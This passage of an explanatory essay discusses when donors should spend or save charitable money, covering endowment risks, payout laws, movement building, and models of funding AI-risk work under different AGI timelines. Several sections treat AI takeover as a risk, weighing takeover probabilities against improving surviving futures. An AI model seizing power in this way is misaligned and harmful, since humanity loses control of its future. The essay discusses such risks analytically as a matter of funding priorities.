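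The argument works only for risks that other investors share. The risk that a government will tax charitable endowments, or that trustees will steal from one, does not lower share prices, so the fund earns no higher return to compensate. A 1% yearly risk of this kind would cut a fund's expected value after a century by 63%, whatever the fund's size. Value drift has the same effect, since a foundation earns nothing extra for the risk that its trustees will change their minds. Estimates of returns can also include the compensation for shared risks but leave out the losses. Wiblin pointed out that studies of past returns often omit markets that went to zero, such as Russia's, and Trammell said this was partly why he avoided using the American stock market's 7% in his own calculations.

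Trammell was unsure whether the danger grows with a fund's size. A huge fund would attract people who want to take it over, but it could also hire better lawyers. Wiblin suggested splitting a fund whenever it became too large. Splitting it would help against a thief or a bad board, but not against a law that applied to all such funds.

### What the law allows

United States law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, ten times the 0.5% discussed above. A foundation that earns 5% after inflation therefore keeps roughly the same real assets. Galle (2016), in *Pay It Forward?*, complained instead that American foundations held about $1 trillion and spent only a tiny fraction of it each year while urgent needs went unmet. Trammell's models imply that spending minimums hurt small, patient funders most, since they have the most to gain from waiting.

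Donor-advised funds have no minimum yearly payout. In June 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced the Accelerating Charitable Efforts (ACE) Act, which would have pressed donors to empty them. Donors could have taken the full tax deduction at once only if the money was distributed within 15 years. They could have had up to 50 years if they postponed the full deduction until the money was paid out. Congress did not pass the bill.

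Private trusts face legal limits on how long they can tie up property. Charitable trusts can generally last forever, but the law may limit how long they can accumulate income. In England and Wales, the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 generally sets that limit at 21 years. A donor planning for centuries also risks legislators becoming unwilling to tolerate a growing amount of unspent charitable money.

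### Building a movement

Recruiting people can bring in money much faster than investing in the stock market. According to Harris, the pledge organisation Giving What We Can estimated that each dollar it received eventually led to $100 in donations to its top charities, with a lower bound of $6. At a 5% return, an invested dollar takes 94 years to grow to $100 and 37 to grow to $6.

Trammell counts movement building as investment only if the recruits go on to invest or recruit others. A campaign might triple a donor's money by attracting enthusiastic newcomers, but if they spend it all the next year, the money has multiplied once and won't keep growing. He therefore preferred long conversations with a few wealthy donors to mass outreach, because a brief message is unlikely to pass on the reasons for waiting.

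He also warned that such estimates can easily be too high. Investing in a factory creates new wealth, whereas recruiting people redirects resources they would otherwise have used for something else. The easiest people to recruit are often those who would have done something similar anyway.

Wiblin worried that a movement devoted mainly to its own growth would look like a Ponzi scheme, and said that such groups had almost always been scams. He also worried that it might fill up with people who understood the theory of when to act but had never accomplished anything. Trammell replied that the growth has a natural end, because once a movement is large, another 7% of resources adds very little impact and spending becomes the better choice. He took the reputational worry somewhat seriously, but thought people would accept the plan if the reasoning was public and correct.

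Wiblin's concern seems the more serious of the two. Outsiders can't easily tell a movement that will spend later from one that never will, and a fraud could just as easily give reasons for waiting. Visible direct work is better evidence of good faith, and Convergence Analysis noted that it can therefore make more punting possible.

### Skills and the timing of work

Labour is harder to save than money. People can't store an hour of work for later, though they can use it to learn, earn or recruit. In a 2014 essay, Toby Ord described how the value of work on a risk depends on when it is done. People working long before a danger arrives can't see clearly what it will look like, so an hour of work nearer the time is usually better directed. But early work can make the worker more capable or bring in more workers, and it can change a field's course before much effort has gone in the wrong direction.

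Ord's other reason for starting early was that some tasks have to be done in sequence, which he called serial depth. Each storey of a skyscraper, for example, rests on the one below, so adding workers at the last minute can't make up for lost time. He was least certain of this factor, because examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

Together these factors favour learning and setting a direction early, and doing specific work later. 80,000 Hours' older guide, *Should you wait to make a difference?*, similarly advised people to mostly build career capital early in their careers, when skills, credentials and contacts bring the highest returns, and later to weigh this against the urgency of their chosen problem. The organisation has also argued that the best jobs for building career capital are often ones that do good directly, which reduces the conflict between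 the two aims.

Value drift also makes training harder to justify. Suppose someone spends the first four years of a 40-year career in training. If they are sure to stay committed, the training is worthwhile if it makes them more than 11% more productive in the remaining years. If they have a 10% chance each year of abandoning altruistic work, it has to make them about 54% more productive, because they may leave before they can use it. The guide advised students and trainees to keep giving a little and to spend time with other altruistic people. If this reduces drift, training would not have to raise their productivity as much to be worthwhile.

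Trammell added that money and labour can be scarce at different times. In 2020 effective altruism had plenty of money and too few people to use it well, but he expected money to attract people until the gap closed. He concluded that a current shortage of people with one's skills is a weak reason to start work early if the more important moment is decades away.

### Direct work that compounds

Aird gave early research that helps build a field as an example of direct work that compounds. Trammell was wary of calling such work an investment, because people can describe almost any spending that way. He thought research resembles investment when it makes all later work more effective by some percentage, but that a donor should still compare it with leaving the money to grow.

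Suppose a $500,000 research project would make all of a community's later spending 1% more effective, and the community plans to spend $20 million over the next ten years and much more after that. Doing the research now instead of in ten years improves only the first $20 million, a gain worth $200,000. The $500,000 would earn about $314,000 in that time if invested, so waiting is better. If the community planned to spend $50 million in those ten years, the gain would be $500,000 and the research should start now. Research is therefore urgent when large decisions will soon depend on it, including the decision about when to spend.

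Laws can compound in a similar way. Convergence Analysis quoted Nicolas Moës, who works on European AI policy, as arguing that people concerned about AGI should help draft the first rules because later laws tend to develop within the limits those rules set. Early influence can therefore last a long time, which also means that a donor who acts before understanding the problem may help entrench a bad rule.

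Some of these benefits also depend less on trustworthy successors. Aird worried that punting may fail in the worlds where it would be most useful, and his list includes a case of this without a catastrophe. If concern for the long-term future becomes rare, longtermist causes will be short of money, which makes savings more valuable, but there will also be fewer people donors could trust to spend them. A binding charter might keep the money on its original purpose, but it would also prevent the trustees from acting on anything they had learned since. A published result or a law already in force can outlast the movement that paid for it, although somebody still has to use it.

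## What AI timelines imply for spending on AI risk

Aird's list includes windows of opportunity, which last only for a limited time. For example, a legislature drafts its first AI law once, and research on controlling a powerful AI system is of little use after someone has built one and lost control of it. The calculations so far have left out these windows by assuming that savings can do at least some good whenever their owner spends them.

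In the break-even rule, the chance that a window closes counts the same as the chance of losing the money. If spending on AI safety achieves nothing once AGI arrives, investing for ten years at 5% is better than giving now only if the chance of AGI within those years is below about 39%. Over three years, the money grows by about 16%, and a 14% chance of AGI would cancel the gain.

A deadline is a reason to spend only if people can do enough before it. If AGI is two years away and a new research group needs three years to produce anything useful, founding it achieves nothing. A donor would do better to fund existing teams, or to keep the money in case AGI comes later.

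### How long the window might last

AI timelines are estimates of when world-changing AI will arrive. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a November essay on the blog of Ethereum cryptocurrency co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes two schools of thought. One expects a technological revolution as big as the industrial revolution or the internet, in which AI does not yet replace everything humans do. The other thinks superintelligent AI powerful enough to destroy the world might be less than three years away. Buterin has medium confidence in his own views and thinks nobody should be more confident than that.

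Opinion has recently moved towards shorter timelines. Tom Davidson, a colleague of MacAskill's at the research organisation Forethought, wrote in November that many people had missed that this shift implies an intelligence explosion is also more likely. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research.

### A model with a deadline of unknown date

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model for AI risk of the kind Aird had asked for. In it, a single funder controls all the money the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence, and the rest grows.

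Research here means the ability to make AGI go well if one had complete control over the system. Influence is the degree of control one has over how AGI is developed, whether through personal contacts or laws. Both can lose value over time, for example when a new technical approach makes old research irrelevant. Influence also becomes more expensive as other people compete for it.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is in any given year. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. A little preparation barely helps, further work then helps a great deal, and beyond some point there is not much left to gain. The user enters a probability for AGI arriving in each year, and the program looks for the spending schedule that maximises

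chance of success = sum over all years of (chance that AGI arrives that year × chance of success given preparedness that year)

A discount rate accounts for other catastrophes. The user can also include a "fire alarm", a late warning of when AGI will arrive that gives the funder time for a final burst of spending.

Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending no more than 3% at the time. The table shows the relative increase in the chance of success from following the best schedule instead of spending 2% a year on research and 2% on influence indefinitely.

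| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| Medium | 39% | 15% | 12% |
| Hard | 12% | 6% | 2% |

Timing therefore matters most when AGI is close and the problem is not too hard. If the problem is hard and AGI is likely to take until 2050, a funder loses almost nothing by ignoring the model.

Because the curve is S-shaped, the best spending rate depends on the funder's budget. A funder with ten times the assumed $4 billion should spend at a much higher rate, because it can reach the steep part of the curve quickly. With a tenth of the assumed budget, it is better to save first and reach the steep part later. Under an S-shaped curve, it can also make sense to bet on long timelines while believing that AGI is probably near, but Cook and Corlouer found this only occasionally. It required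 a low chance of success now, steep gains within reach over the next few decades, and a low discount rate.

In the model, a late warning that let funders spend a tenth of their money over six months raised the measure of success by 36%, and one that let them spend a fifth over a year raised it by 56%. Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning also raised the best rate of spending beforehand. If Yudkowsky is right that no clear sign will come, funders will get none of this gain.

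The comparison with actual spending is out of date. Cook and Corlouer published it on 24 October 2022, weeks before FTX collapsed, and their main estimate assumed that the community's capital was growing at 20% a year. Assuming slower growth lowered the best spending rate, but it remained above the rate at which funders were then spending. The 5% to 35% range also depends on guesses about how steeply returns diminish, and the model handles exogenous learning poorly, which matters most for people with long timelines.

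### Why an earlier model recommended less

An earlier toy model by Dickens gave much lower rates. In it, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If there has been enough research by the time AGI arrives, donors can spend what remains on other good things, and if not, everyone dies.

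If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best plan is to spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, and then about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% a year after that. If the median is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for fifty years.

The most important difference between the two models is how they value money after AGI. Dickens assumed that leftover money would still do good, whereas Cook and Corlouer counted only the chance that AGI goes well, so any money left at the end of their model is wasted. In an earlier draft, Dickens tried a version much closer to theirs. The optimal share to spend each decade was far larger in that version, and under some conditions it was best to spend everything at once. Cook and Corlouer also assumed faster growth and a rising price for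 influence, both of which favour spending sooner.

Dickens later adapted his model to labour, in reply to a reader who thought people were scarcer than money. He assumed that recruiting and training increased the workforce by 20% a year, with AGI again most likely around 2050. In the model, all labour then went into recruiting and training until 2050, and direct research began only after that. Dickens was not sure he had modelled labour correctly, but the result shows how strongly high growth favours waiting, even with a deadline.

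### Giving in equal instalments

In May 2026 Dickens proposed a simpler method for his own giving. He had put much of the money from a technology job into a donor-advised fund, now earned very little, and wanted to decide how much of the fund to give away each year. He assumed that his money would stop mattering after the singularity, his word for the transition to transformative AI. Because he was unsure whether early or late donations do more good, he wanted to give the same amount every year until the singularity.

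If he knew the transition was five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year. If it was ten years away, he would give 10%. With even odds, he commits half the money to each plan:

- In each of the first five years he gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10%, or 15%.
- In each of the next five years, if the transition has not happened, he gives 0.5 × 10%, or 5%.

If the transition comes after five years, he will have given away 75% of the money and the rest will go unused. If it comes after ten, he will have given away all of it.

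The same method works with a full probability distribution. Dickens tried two distributions with a median of seven years, and under both he got about 20% of the money for the first year and smaller amounts after that. The first-year share is more than a seventh because the chance of an earlier transition raises it by more than the chance of a later one lowers it. He advises recalculating before each donation, since every year without a transition changes the odds.

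A commenter objected that the method leaves out investment returns, which could be very large for AI investments. Some specialised funds had done so well that the commenter thought it reasonable to expect returns of 50% to 100% a year. At 50% a year, money grows 7.6-fold in five years. The commenter also suggested that if AI and its supply chains are 3% of the world's capital today and become most of it, owning a share of them would return about thirty times the investment.

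Dickens replied that he usually assumes 5% after inflation, which would barely change his results. He did not think a few excellent years were evidence of more to come, since other investors can see them too, and stocks that do very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. Anyone who expects 50% needs a reason to think the market still has not understood AI. Dickens is right about past performance, but his reply does not rule out such a reason.

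### Saving for the intelligence explosion

In July 2026, MacAskill and Davidson argued that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion instead of before it. They made this argument in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast episode about research still in progress. They think the market is underpricing transformative AI, and that a philanthropist who takes it seriously could plausibly see investments grow 10 to 100 times. Unlike MacAskill's earlier case for saving, this one assumes that a critical period is close.

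The argument requires money to remain useful after AGI, and Forethought's researchers gave several reasons it might. Organisations now grow slowly because good staff are hard to find. Once AI can fully substitute for human workers, a donor could pay for as much skilled labour as their budget allows and direct it to computer security, pandemic defences or research on how AI systems work internally. Prices would also change quickly, and a donor who adapted faster than large institutions might find extraordinary bargains.

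MacAskill and Davidson also discussed the risks that new donors might crowd out old ones and that too much spending could attract grifters. Donors could guard against value drift by irrevocably handing their money to independent foundations bound by a constitution. MacAskill worried most that giving well on a large scale might depend on lessons that people can learn only one after another in the real world, which no amount of AI labour could speed up.

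They thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is diminishing returns. Someone with $10,000 can give all of it to the best project available today, while someone with $10 billion would soon run out of excellent projects, so they have more to gain if AI labour creates new ones.

The investments could also fail to grow as hoped. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted had got an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher. If the alternative is tenfold growth, a 10% chance of such a crash still gives an average return of about nine times the original sum. A crash would probably also mean that AI was advancing more slowly, so the money would be needed less urgently. The bigger danger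 for this plan is that the investments do very well but the donor can no longer do anything useful with the money.

### The reply from Manifund

MacAskill showed a draft to Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects. In it, he estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029, or about 1.5% a year. Carol N (2026) responded for Manifund in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. She thought the figure should be 30% to 50%, or roughly 9% to 15% a year. Forethought had not published MacAskill's draft by early December 2026.

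Carol N's main objection is that other donors' money will grow just as fast, because the people who expect an intelligence explosion already own AI shares. In the reply's example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of all philanthropic funding this year. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, another $100 billion a year, also held in AI shares, will have grown to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion will be only about 1% of the total.

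Investment growth cancels out in this example, so the donor's share falls only because so much new money arrives. MacAskill does expect a lot of it. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (nescio13, 2026) reports that MacAskill told *The Sunday Times* the Anthropic flotation had brought "a huge unlock of charitable money" that would arrive in stages over the next year. But $100 billion a year is a very generous estimate, especially for a single cause.

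The example also assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the funding, which means assuming logarithmic returns to giving. If so, a dollar given now does fifty times as much good as one given later, however fast AI shares rise. If the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the square root of total funding, a dollar saved until all donors' investments have grown tenfold does a little under half as much good as one given now. If they grow a hundredfold, it does about 1.4 times as much. Very high investment returns can therefore justify waiting even when every other donor earns them, but only if returns to giving diminish fairly slowly.

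Carol N also argued that new organisations need years to decide what to do and to earn trust, and that donors need practice. MacAskill had said in the podcast that the best use of money now may be to make it possible to give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. Carol N agreed but thought that ordinary grants to good projects mostly do this already. In a comment, David Denkenberger, who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, gave examples of work with long lead times, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. The point about lead times is the most convincing part of the reply, since it matches the worry MacAskill raised about his own argument.

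The two sides also disagree about how much a large donor could usefully spend today. MacAskill estimated that there were good opportunities to spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carol N pointed to the $20 billion expected to go into the 2026 American elections and argued that having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. Spending on that scale shows that politics can absorb money, but not how much good another dollar would do. Carol N was also uneasy about giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, which seemed close to letting it take over, and preferred to spend while humans still hold power.

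### How much surviving futures differ

Under the reply, Denkenberger quoted a harsher response from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "so bonkers" that he could not understand how MacAskill had reached it. He thinks money that donors save will have lost most of its value by the time they spend it, because either humanity will already have lost, or it will be winning and funding will be abundant. He accepted that people might hedge or save for their own use, but objected that investing in AI could also speed up the danger.

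Carol N replied that MacAskill and Mowshowitz start from different views of what happens if humanity survives. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary so much in value that steering towards the best of them matters more than preventing extinction. On that view, there is still a lot worth funding after AI has turned out not to kill everyone.

MacAskill and Mia Taylor had set out the arithmetic in January, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). If a donor reduces the risk that AI takes over, the benefit is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. If a donor instead makes such a future better, the benefit is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

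On a scale where 1 is a future that avoids all the failures they considered, MacAskill's estimates for a transition around 2035 imply that a future without takeover is worth about 0.07, and Taylor's imply 0.27. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%, raising the value of a future without takeover by 0.01 adds 0.008 in expected value. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.0007 on MacAskill's figure and 0.0027 on Taylor's. For someone who puts the value of a future without takeover at 0.9, cutting the risk adds 0.009, slightly more than raising the value does.

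One point of value may be much harder to gain than one point of risk reduction, and MacAskill and Taylor described their estimates as rough. To conclude from a wide spread of futures that the best time to influence them is later, one must also assume that donors will see more clearly what to do once the intelligence explosion has begun and will still have the power to do it.

### Whether short timelines deserve more weight

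Many people working on AI risk focus on scenarios where AGI comes soon, because fewer others will have prepared for them and the risk of takeover is higher. Forethought's note accepts both points but argues that longer timelines have advantages too. They leave more time to build up money, skilled people and understanding, and a slower transition would give institutions more time to respond.

MacAskill and Taylor compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They estimated that a future without takeover is worth 30% to 50% more if the date is 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They rated 2045 below 2035 because authoritarian governments, particularly China's, would probably have more influence by then. They argue only briefly that the United States will lose its lead,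 although 2035's top ranking depends heavily on this assumption.

On these figures, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to reduce it by as much as 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do equal good. Forethought's researchers thought experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once might well manage this. Funders would find it harder, because few projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars so quickly. Forethought's researchers advised funders who want to prevent takeover to focus on dates closer to 2035, and people trying to improve the future in other ways to focus on timelines of ten years or more. The note compares only how much someone could achieve in each scenario, so anyone using it also needs to consider how likely each scenario is.

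For a donor deciding in December 2026, the 2027 scenario leaves about a year, which is enough to expand existing teams but hardly enough to build new ones. A donor focused on 2035 may also have to start funding some projects now for them to matter by then. Helping to build a field of AI safety research in China would probably take many years, and a politician who wins a state office now may need most of a decade to reach an influential national one.
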